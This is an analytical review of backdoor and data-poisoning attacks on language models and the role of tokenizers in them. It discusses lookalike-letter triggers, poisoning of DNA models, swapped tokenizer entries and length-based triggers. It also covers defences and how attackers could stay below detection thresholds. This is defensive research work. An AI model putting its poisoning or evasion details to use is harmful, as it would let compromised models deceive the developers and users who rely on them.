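| Model | Solved, original problems | Solved, worst of five variants | Share of successes lost |
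|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 32.9% | 14.9% | 55% |
| Bytes | 26.2% | 18.7% | 29% |
| Trained mostly on tokens, run on bytes | 32.9% | 19.1% | 42% |

The tokenizer model scores higher before the alterations but lower after them. Changes in formatting, such as extra spaces and different indentation, cause the largest gap and barely affect the byte model. The test has only 164 problems, so the byte model's final lead of 3.8 percentage points is about six problems. None of the alterations involves lookalike letters.

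More training data can achieve a similar effect. Pagnoni and colleagues tested models on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending of a short passage, after deleting, repeating or spacing out characters or changing their case. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 56.9% for a model with Llama 3's tokenizer and from 80.6% to 64.3% for the Byte Latent Transformer. Llama 3.1, which also uses a tokenizer but trained on 16 times as much text, fell from 80.7% to 64.3%. (The byte model's five separate scores actually average 65.1%, so the published average may be slightly too low.)

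Khadangi repeated this test with five byte-level designs of about 100 million parameters. DeepMem scored 30.3% on normal text and between 26.9% and 29.8% on altered text, and the other four scored similarly. These small drops are weak evidence of robustness. Each HellaSwag question has four answer choices, so guessing scores about 25%, and a model that barely exceeds that on normal text has little accuracy to lose. The comparison also included no model with a tokenizer.

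### Coping with noise and resisting a trigger

Robustness tests measure whether a model still answers correctly on altered text when nothing in its training linked the alteration to a different answer. A backdoor attack creates that link. To resist it, a model would have to be unable to distinguish the altered text from the normal text, or be strongly biased toward ignoring the difference.

XGLM's tokenizer can't distinguish styled letters from ordinary ones, so an attacker can't use them as a trigger in that model. A byte-level model without normalisation can always distinguish them, even if it handles styled text well. On one of Pagnoni and colleagues' spelling tasks, the Byte Latent Transformer scored 99.9%, while the comparison model with Llama 3's tokenizer scored 1.1%. A model with such good access to spelling has the information it needs to learn a particular misspelling as a trigger.

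Reading bytes removes most of the rare tokens. A vocabulary of 256 bytes has no entries like " SolidGoldMagikarp", and only a few byte values get almost no training. But a byte can still be rare in the data that the attacker poisons, as the byte 0xD0 would be in English film reviews, so training on clean reviews would hardly change its embedding.

Byte-level models still encounter rare sequences, such as the six bytes of "grеat" with a Cyrillic е. They have to learn ordinary words as byte sequences too, since a single byte means very little, so it would be surprising if they could learn "great" but not "grеat".

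The Byte Latent Transformer also brings back something like a large vocabulary. To each byte's own vector, it adds vectors for the strings of three to eight bytes that end there:

$$e_i = x_i + \sum_{n=3}^{8} E_n\big(\text{Hash}(g_{i,n})\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of byte $i$, $g_{i,n}$ is the string of $n$ bytes ending at that byte, and $E_n$ is a table of vectors for strings of that length. A hash function assigns each string to one of 500,000 rows, so different strings can share a row. The three bytes "r", D0 and B5 would look up a different row from the English "r", "e" and "a". That row might be almost untrained, or it might be used mostly by a common string, in which case clean text would keep changing it. The outcome depends on the hash function, which an attacker who plants only text does not control.

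Zheng and colleagues train models mostly on tokens but run them on bytes. If an attacker planted 500 pages, the model would train on about 450 of them as tokens and 50 as bytes. Users could trigger the backdoor only through bytes, so what the model learned from the token pages would have to carry over. Ordinary knowledge carries over well in their larger models, and a planted association might too, but they didn't test one.

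### Three triggers in two DNA models

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, planted triggers in two language models that read DNA, which is written in four letters (A, C, G and T). One, a 100-million-parameter version of Evo 2, reads one letter at a time. The other, an 800-million-parameter model from the GENERator family, reads blocks of six letters. Its vocabulary has an entry for each of the $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible blocks, plus 32 special entries.

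The first trigger was the TATA box, a short sequence that helps mark where a cell should begin copying many genes. The second was a sequence to which CTCF, a protein that helps organise how DNA folds, attaches. The third was a nullomer, a short sequence that doesn't occur anywhere in the training data. The triggers differed slightly between the models because GENERator's had to be a whole number of blocks long.

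Each poisoned example was a long stretch of real DNA with a trigger inserted at a random place and the next 1,000 to 2,000 letters overwritten with a fixed payload. The payload was a long run of the letter A for the TATA box and CTCF triggers and a repeating pattern for the nullomer. They trained both models from scratch and increased the amount of poison as training went on. During training, they tested saved copies of each model on prompts that ended in a trigger and counted how often the model continued with exactly the payload. The table shows the cumulative share of poisoned examples at which this activation rate passed 80%.

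| Trigger | Single letters (Evo 2) | Blocks of six letters (GENERator) |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | about 0.6% | about 0.55% |
| TATA box | between 0.63% and 0.76% | never, up to 2% |
| Nullomer | about 0.69% | about 0.80% |

At the end of training, the Evo 2 model wrote the payload after all 50 prompts in which the trigger followed real DNA, and this held for each of the three triggers. On prompts without a trigger, neither model did measurably worse than an unpoisoned one.

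None of the triggers had a detectable effect below a poison share of about 0.35%, but that doesn't establish a safe level. Each model was trained once, with the share rising over time, so low shares occurred only early in training. Koilakos and colleagues add that concentrating the poison near the end favours the attacker, because little clean training follows to dilute it.

These shares also amount to many poisoned examples. The Evo 2 run used 2.88 million training examples, so 1% is 28,800. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for their gibberish backdoor, although gibberish is a much less exact payload than a fixed sequence of 1,000 letters.

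Koilakos and colleagues then changed one or two letters in the trigger and tested the fully poisoned models again. The activation rates are for prompts in which the changed trigger followed real DNA.

| Trigger | Model | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Evo 2 | 40% | 8% |
| CTCF | GENERator | 54% | 27% |
| Nullomer | Evo 2 | 26% | 0% |
| Nullomer | GENERator | 86% | 49% |

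The backdoor was more specific in Evo 2, which reads single letters, than in GENERator, which reads blocks of letters. This was the case even though changing one letter of the nullomer alters one of four blocks in GENERator but only one of 20 units in Evo 2. One possible reason is that three intact blocks were often enough to trigger the payload.

The two-letter column isn't a fair comparison, because the GENERator test put both changes in the same block, while in Evo 2 they could fall anywhere in the trigger. If the same difference held for text, a backdoor in a byte-level model would respond to fewer near misses and be harder to find by trying similar strings.

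### Why one trigger failed

GENERator's tokenizer splits its TATA trigger, ACGCCTATATAT, into the blocks ACGCCT and ATATAT. The second is the third most common of the 4,096 blocks and occurs about 31 million times in the training data. The run had about 27,000 poisoned examples, so the payload followed ATATAT in fewer than one case in a thousand:

$$\frac{27{,}000}{31{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.087\%$$

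The payload starts with the block AAAAAA, which naturally follows ATATAT 0.16% of the time. Poisoning would raise that probability to about 0.25% in a model that used only the last block to predict the next one. The poisoned model gave AAAAAA a median probability of 0.21% after ATATAT. After the CTCF and nullomer triggers, it gave the first payload block a median probability above 99%.

So GENERator almost ignored the first block of the trigger. Using both blocks would have worked better, because Koilakos and colleagues had removed the pair ACGCCT, ATATAT from the clean data, so the payload always followed it in training. They attribute the failure to the first block's small effect on the prediction. Replacing ATATAT with another block of similar frequency changed the model's prediction 2.8 times as much as replacing ACGCCT. But they measured this in the unpoisoned model, which hadn't been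 trained on the trigger, so the result doesn't fully explain why training on 27,000 examples didn't make the model rely more on the first block.

The paper also overstates how rare the last blocks of the two successful triggers are, calling the CTCF one "three orders of magnitude rarer" than ATATAT. That figure compares their ranks, about 1,000th and third, rather than how often they occur. By the paper's own ratios of poisoned to natural occurrences, both blocks appear 6 to 7 million times, about a fifth as often as ATATAT. GENERator trained on about 22 billion blocks, an average of 5.4 million for each of the 4,096 possible blocks. The two successful triggers therefore ended in blocks of ordinary frequency, so a backdoor here didn't need a rare token, only one that wasn't among the most common.

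The frequency of the last token can't be the whole explanation either, because Evo 2 learned the TATA trigger. Its last token is the letter T, one of only four, which must occur billions of times in the 23.6 billion letters of training data. Based on the ratio of poisoned to natural occurrences, this trigger should have been more than a hundred times harder to learn than the one that failed. Evo 2 probably learned it because a single letter gives almost no information about what comes next, so a letter-level model has to rely on long sequences from the start. A block of six letters is informative enough that GENERator could often predict what comes next from the last block alone.

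Triggers also have to line up with GENERator's six-letter blocks. Koilakos and colleagues inserted them only at positions divisible by six, because a shift of one letter would have turned the same DNA into entirely different blocks. In a letter-level model, the trigger produces the same tokens at any position. Both differences make the letter-level model the easier target for an attacker who can only submit sequences to a public database.

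### How far the comparison goes

The tokenizer is only one of several differences between the two models. GENERator is eight times as large and is an ordinary transformer, while Evo 2 mostly uses Hyena layers instead. GENERator trained only on genes from organisms such as animals, plants and fungi, while Evo 2 also trained on bacterial DNA. GENERator processed more than five times as many letters. Its TATA trigger was two letters shorter and had the fewest blocks of its three triggers. Each trigger had only one run, so chance could also have played a part, although a trigger that showed no effect at any dose up to 2% is unlikely to have been close to working.

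Model size alone probably doesn't explain why the letter-level model learned its triggers so readily. Koilakos and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on 50,000 stretches of human DNA, training 0.41% as many parameters as the base model has. With 860 poisoned examples (1.72%), the CTCF trigger worked 11.8% of the time, and with 1,720 (3.44%) it worked 76.0% of the time. The model never wrote the payload for prompts from unrelated regions. Natural sequences that resembled the trigger set off the payload only at higher poisoning rates, and did so 32.0% of the time when about a third of the training set was poisoned.

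DNA is also a poor stand-in for altered English words. It has only four letters, so all of these triggers are rare sequences of common letters. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model without a subword vocabulary can learn a rare sequence, but it gives no evidence about rare bytes such as D0 in an English corpus.

The payload also began right after the trigger, which made the last block especially important. In a film-review classifier, the label depends on the whole review and may come many words after the trigger, so a common final token such as the "at" in "grеat" might not hinder the attack.

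Altıntaş and colleagues' set-up would allow a much cleaner test for text. Researchers could plant the same lookalike trigger in the training data of all 14 models and compare attack success rates, and only the tokenizer could account for the differences. The test would need to control the number of planted documents that each model trains on, because a byte model trained on the same number of units covers less than half as much text as any of the others.

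### Four designs compared

The table shows what each design offers an attacker who alters a character. Entries marked "Inferred" follow from how the design works, and no experiment described here has tested them.

| | Unknown token (BERT) | Byte fallback (Llama 2) | Byte-level BPE (GPT models, Llama 3) | Tokenizer-free (ByT5, Byte Latent Transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike missing from the vocabulary | the whole word becomes one placeholder | one token per byte, between the remaining pieces | one or more tokens for its bytes, between the remaining pieces | its own bytes, with the rest of the word unchanged |
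| Two missing lookalikes in the same word | same input | different inputs | different inputs | different inputs |
| Under-trained entries that odd characters can reach | none, since all become the same token (inferred) | a few byte tokens, such as F1 (inferred) | byte tokens and leftover fragments (inferred) | a few bytes, and hashed strings in the Byte Latent Transformer (inferred) |
| What the trigger is likely to be | the unknown token, perhaps in a certain position | a rare sequence (inferred) | a rare sequence (inferred) | a rare byte sequence, or a byte that is rare in the poisoned data (inferred) |
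| Accidental activation | likely in text with emoji or foreign names (inferred) | unlikely (inferred) | unlikely (inferred) | unlikely (inferred) |
| Closest experiment | lookalikes worked in 97.91% of tests with 87 poisoned comments | plain strings such as "BadMagic" worked in Llama 2 | Greek letters and emoji worked in a code model, CodeT5 | rare DNA sequences worked in Evo 2, which reads letters |

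## What can be done at the level of the tokenizer?

The most direct defence against an altered letter is to change it back before tokenization. If software replaces the Cyrillic е in "grеat" with a Latin e, the planted review contains the ordinary word "great" and gives the model no unusual tokens to learn. The review still has the wrong label, but a few dozen wrong labels among thousands of reviews do little harm. Developers can also search for suspicious words, change how the tokenizer splits text, and check the tokenizer's files for tampering.

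### Cleaning up the text

NFKC doesn't convert Cyrillic letters to the Latin letters they resemble, so a developer needs an extra table, such as Unicode's list of confusable characters. Applying that table to every character would corrupt Russian text. A narrower rule changes letters only in words that mix alphabets, converting them to the alphabet that most of the word uses. This repairs "grеat", leaves ordinary Russian words unchanged, and would probably fix many of the scanning errors in mixed-alphabet Uzbek.

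The narrower rule still damages some legitimate text. Physicists write the energy of a photon as hν, with a Latin h and the Greek letter nu, and the rule might turn this into "hv". The rule also misses words written entirely in lookalikes. The Russian word "сор" (litter) looks the same as the English "cop", and software has to check the language of the surrounding text to tell whether it is the Russian word or a disguised "cop".

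Invisible characters are easy to delete, but some of them have a purpose. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside words, Khmer writers use zero-width spaces to separate words, and zero-width joiners combine emoji into a single family emoji. Deleting these characters only between Latin letters would protect English words and leave the other uses intact, but an attacker could still hide a trigger in Persian or Khmer text.

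XGLM lost little accuracy on styled letters because its tokenizer converts them to ordinary ones. This is the closest evidence that such cleaning works, but the experiment involved no backdoors, so it shows only that cleaning can hide an alteration from the model.

Developers should apply the same normalization rules in training and in use. If they clean only the incoming text, the model still learns the backdoor from the training data, and the backdoor can be triggered whenever someone runs the model without the filter. If they clean only the training data, the model doesn't learn the trigger, but altered letters and invisible characters later reach it as tokens it has hardly seen. In Persian, that could affect a lot of ordinary text. Storing the rules in the tokenizer file, as SentencePiece does, makes a mismatch less likely.

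### Searching for trigger words

Some scans need only the training data. The BFClass paper suggests plotting each word's frequency against its label purity, the share of reviews containing the word that have the word's most common label. A rare trigger has a purity near 100%, so it stands out from ordinary words of similar frequency.

Very rare words often have perfect purity by chance. If half the reviews are positive and a word has nothing to do with the label, the probability that all $n$ reviews containing it have the same label is

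$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}$$

If half the reviews are positive, a word unrelated to sentiment has a 25% chance of appearing under only one label when it occurs in three reviews, but about a one in 524,000 chance when it occurs in 20. A scan for words that appear under only one label could therefore ignore those in fewer than 20 reviews and still catch most practical attacks on a classifier like BERT, because those attacks needed at least 64 planted reviews. Words such as "masterpiece" would still cause false alarms, because reviewers use them mostly in praise.

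A trigger word's position can also expose it. When Li and colleagues inserted "director" at the same position in 0.5% of the reviews, it appeared there about 20 times as often as at an average position. An attacker can avoid this by varying the position, but then has to poison more of the data.

Other scans test the trained model. Kurita and colleagues added each vocabulary word to sample texts, measured how often it flipped the label, and plotted this rate against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. In the models for film reviews and offensive posts, the triggers stood out as rare words with very high flip rates. They were less clear in the spam filter, where the attack worked only about 58% of the time. Kurita and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates, and expect that detecting triggers of several words will require better methods.

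Li and colleagues scanned for the five trigger words in their attack by testing every candidate word on 100 random texts. The scan found all five, but only 5.6% of the words it flagged in the IMDB reviews were triggers, so about 84 were false alarms. They suspect that the tokenizer is partly responsible, because a harmless word can share subword pieces with a trigger.

BFClass narrows the search with ELECTRA, a model trained to detect words that another model has swapped into a text. ELECTRA picks the most suspicious token in each training review. For each token, BFClass counts the picks under each review label and compares the highest count with the minimum that a working trigger should need. It calculates this threshold from the earlier relation between a word's frequency and the poison it needs, converted from a percentage into a number of reviews. BFClass flagged the planted word "director",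 which had a count of 393 and a threshold of 282, but not "the", which had a count of 713 and a threshold of 3,679.

BFClass then removes the planted reviews. It discards reviews in which ELECTRA picked a flagged word. If a flagged word appears in any other review, BFClass deletes the word and checks whether the poisoned model changes its answer. On IMDB, it removed 96.9% of the planted reviews, along with roughly 100 of about 40,000 clean ones.

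The table shows the results on IMDB after each defence. For comparison, the last row gives the results for a model trained without the planted reviews. ONION (Qi et al., 2020) filters the incoming text instead of the training data.

| Defence | Real triggers among flagged words | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9% | 84.7% |
| Testing every word | 5.6% | 18.4% | 84.9% |
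| ONION | – | 18.3% | 80.2% |
| BFClass | 100% | 16.2% | 85.1% |
| Clean data only | – | 17.0% | 85.0% |

After BFClass, the attack success rate was no higher than the unpoisoned model's, so BFClass removed essentially all of the backdoor's effect. It took 26 minutes, compared with 220 for testing every word.

These figures probably overstate how well BFClass works, because Li and colleagues derived the threshold from attacks on the same dataset and chose a poisoning rate high enough for the attack to work. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate could stay below the threshold. An attacker who always puts "director" in the same position could also stay below it, since this worked almost every time with about 212 planted reviews, fewer than the 282 that the threshold requires. The position check would catch the second attack, so the two scans are worth running together.

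BFClass seems able to catch altered letters in the toxic-comment experiment, which had about 29,200 training comments and needed only 87 planted ones. If unknown tokens hardly ever occurred in the clean comments, the threshold would be 0.15% of the comments, or 44, so ELECTRA would have to pick the unknown token in just over half of the planted comments. This calculation assumes that the frequency relation for film reviews also applies to these comments.

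Testing every altered word is much harder in a model without an unknown token. With 30,000 words of five letters each and ten lookalikes per letter, there are 1.5 million spellings with one changed letter, and testing each on 100 texts would take 150 million runs of the model. Testing each lookalike in only a few words would take fewer runs, and might be enough if the backdoor also responds to similar strings.

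### Filtering out surprising words

ONION measures a text's perplexity with GPT-2 and deletes a word if the perplexity drops sharply without it. Altered words should be easy to catch this way, since GPT-2 should almost always assign a low probability to a Cyrillic letter inside an English word. But deleting "grеat" from a review also removes the reviewer's opinion, so the classifier may get the review wrong even though the backdoor stays inactive.

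ONION also deletes harmless words. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, accuracy on clean text fell by 4.6 percentage points on IMDB and 6.2 points on SST-2. It was slow as well, processing one IMDB review every 20 seconds, while the classifier alone handled 68 reviews per second. GPT-2 has to evaluate the text again for every word that ONION considers deleting. (These figures come from the developers of a competing defence, though they say they tuned ONION's threshold carefully.)

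A simpler filter could look for words that split into unusually many tokens. It would have to calculate the ratio of tokens to characters for each word, because one altered word barely changes the ratio for a whole text. A 200-word review might have 260 tokens, and an altered word that splits into four tokens instead of one would add only three, or about 1%. Even for single words, a high ratio is a weak sign of tampering, because typos, unusual names, technical terms and text in poorly covered languages also split into many tokens. In BERT, an altered word may become a single unknown token, which this filter would miss. Checking for mixed alphabets inside a word is a more direct test and doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

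### Changing the vocabulary

Auditing the vocabulary removes a different kind of trigger. Developers can run Land and Bartolo's tests for under-trained tokens and remove the entries that fail. In a BPE tokenizer, this means deleting the merge that creates the token, and any merges that depend on it, so that the text splits into smaller, better-trained tokens.

A model can apparently do without many of its merges. Sawada and Goyal deleted random merges from Qwen-2's tokenizer, which has 151,645 vocabulary entries, and found that performance stayed fairly stable even with 115,604 removed. With 149,802 removed, the score for how closely the model's continuations of scientific abstracts resembled human writing fell from 0.904 to 0.170. Deleting a few thousand under-trained tokens should therefore have little effect on performance, although Sawada and Goyal chose their deletions at random and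 didn't test this.

Developers can avoid many of these tokens by training the tokenizer on the same data as the model, which probably helps explain why GPT-NeoX has so few. The benefit may shrink if they filter the data after training the tokenizer, because filtering can remove the texts that put a token in the vocabulary.

Neither measure does much about lookalike letters, because an audit of single tokens can't find a rare sequence of well-trained ones.

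### Splitting words at random

Tokenizers normally split a given word the same way every time, so a trigger planted in 250 documents produces the same tokens in each one. Random tokenization varies the split during training, for example by skipping some merges at random, as BPE-dropout does. A model that sees the trigger split in several ways has fewer examples of any one token sequence, which might weaken the backdoor.

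The effect on a lookalike trigger would probably be small. Suppose a tokenizer skips each merge 10% of the time, and "gr" and "at" each need one merge. The altered word would keep its usual split of "gr", "е", "at" in

$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$$

of cases, or about 200 of the 250 documents. More importantly, random splitting can't remove the Cyrillic letter. It might split the letter into its two bytes, but they would still be in the middle of an English word. The method should have more effect on triggers that depend on a single under-trained token, since skipping one merge is enough to break up the token.

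Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested random tokenization against a different threat, in which someone changes how a question is split into tokens without changing its text. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. After normal fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points when the questions had random splits. It fell to 6.1% when an attack searched for the most harmful split.

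They then fine-tuned the model on randomly split text. Their best method against the attack gives equal probability to every possible split with a given number of extra tokens, and it kept accuracy at 69.6%. An earlier method, StochasTok, can't produce some of these splits because it repeatedly splits tokens in two. If a vocabulary has "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", StochasTok will never split "revolution" into those three pieces.

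Random splitting didn't reduce accuracy on normally split questions by much, and it doesn't slow the model down in use. But splitting half as many times as there are tokens makes the training text 50% longer, which uses more computation and leaves less room for other text. Changing the examples in the prompt without any training helped much less.

Steger and colleagues tested only question answering and planted no backdoors. Their attack also requires control over how the text is split, which someone who plants web pages doesn't have. Random splitting might even help an attacker who plants a backdoor. In Steger and colleagues' experiments, random splitting taught the model to give the right answer however the question was split, and it could equally teach the model to recognise a trigger however the trigger was split. To test the defence, researchers would need to plant the same trigger in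 models trained with and without random splitting, then compare attack success rates on the usual split and on other splits.

### Checking the tokenizer file

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the tokenizer itself. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who downloads a model, changes a few entries in its tokenizer's vocabulary, and publishes the result without changing the model's weights. When the altered tokenizer reads a certain word, it gives the model the token ID of another word.

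In one example, a translation model received the tokens for "normal person" instead of "Hillary Clinton", and its German translation referred to a "Normale Person". The attack worked on all test sentences for three translation models, with no measurable effect on the translation of other text. In sentiment classification, replacing words such as "good" with words of the opposite meaning worked 78% to 87% of the time. The SST-2 success rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests a test set of only 32 sentences, so the differences between models on SST-2 mean little.

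Checking the weights can't reveal this attack, because it doesn't change them. Encoding a text and decoding it again won't reveal it either. If two words have swapped token IDs, the altered tokenizer swaps them back when it decodes, so the output matches the original text.

Comparing the files with the publisher's originals is more reliable. Kurita and colleagues recommend checksums for downloaded weights. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. The same check works for tokenizer files, but it only shows that the copy matches the original, so the user still has to trust the publisher.

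Without a trusted copy, a user can look for inconsistencies. In GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, token numbers follow the order in which merges were learned, so swapping two numbers breaks the sequence. Not every tokenizer has such a simple order. Huang and colleagues suggest that sites hosting models could restrict who publishes them or test every upload for triggers, but they didn't try either defence. They expect the tests to be expensive and unable to guarantee a result.

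Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss damage to a tokenizer. When Sawada and Goyal shuffled Qwen-2's merges, accuracy on ARC's multiple-choice questions fell only from 0.869 to 0.853, but the score for how closely the model's longer texts resembled human writing fell from 0.904 to 0.245. They also found that a tokenizer can work almost as well without the merge list, by always taking the longest matching vocabulary entry. That would protect against a corrupted merge list, but not against swapped vocabulary entries.

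### Triggers without unusual tokens

All of these defences look for something odd in the text or the tokenizer, but a trigger can consist entirely of ordinary text. *MetaBackdoor* (May 2026) trained models to misbehave when an input reached a certain length, such as 90 tokens. The poisoned examples were normal texts of the right length with the attacker's chosen label. With 90 such examples, the average attack success rate was 91.4%, and it approached 100% when about 5% of the training data was poisoned.

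The text has no lookalikes to convert, no rare words to flag and no under-trained tokens to remove. At its most aggressive setting, ONION cut the inputs from an average of 100 tokens to 89.9, but the attack still worked 90.5% of the time. The small drop in the attack's success rate happened only because some inputs had become too short, not because ONION had found the trigger.

The backdoor apparently depends on the distances between tokens, which the model uses to track their order. The researchers gave a poisoned model texts of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to trigger the backdoor, but tripled the distances between the token positions. The model gave the attacker's label every time. Shifting all the positions by the same amount had no effect.

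STRIP is a defence that mixes an input with other texts and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. It detected the backdoor only when the added text made the input long enough to activate it. The mixing added about 60 tokens, so inputs of 65 to 70 tokens went well past the 90-token threshold, while those of 25 to 34 mostly stayed near or below it and gave almost no signal.

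Random tokenization would at least change the number of tokens, which might further weaken a backdoor triggered by an exact length. That trigger is already fragile, and its success rate fell to 78.1% when the training data included 100 correctly labeled texts of that length. A backdoor triggered by any length above a threshold would be harder to disrupt, because many inputs would stay above the threshold. Its success rate fell only to 94.9% when the training data included 100 correctly labeled long texts.

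The researchers say developers could find such backdoors by giving a model texts with similar meaning but different lengths and looking for sudden changes in its answers. This tests the model's behaviour rather than its tokenizer, and the developer has to already suspect length as a trigger.
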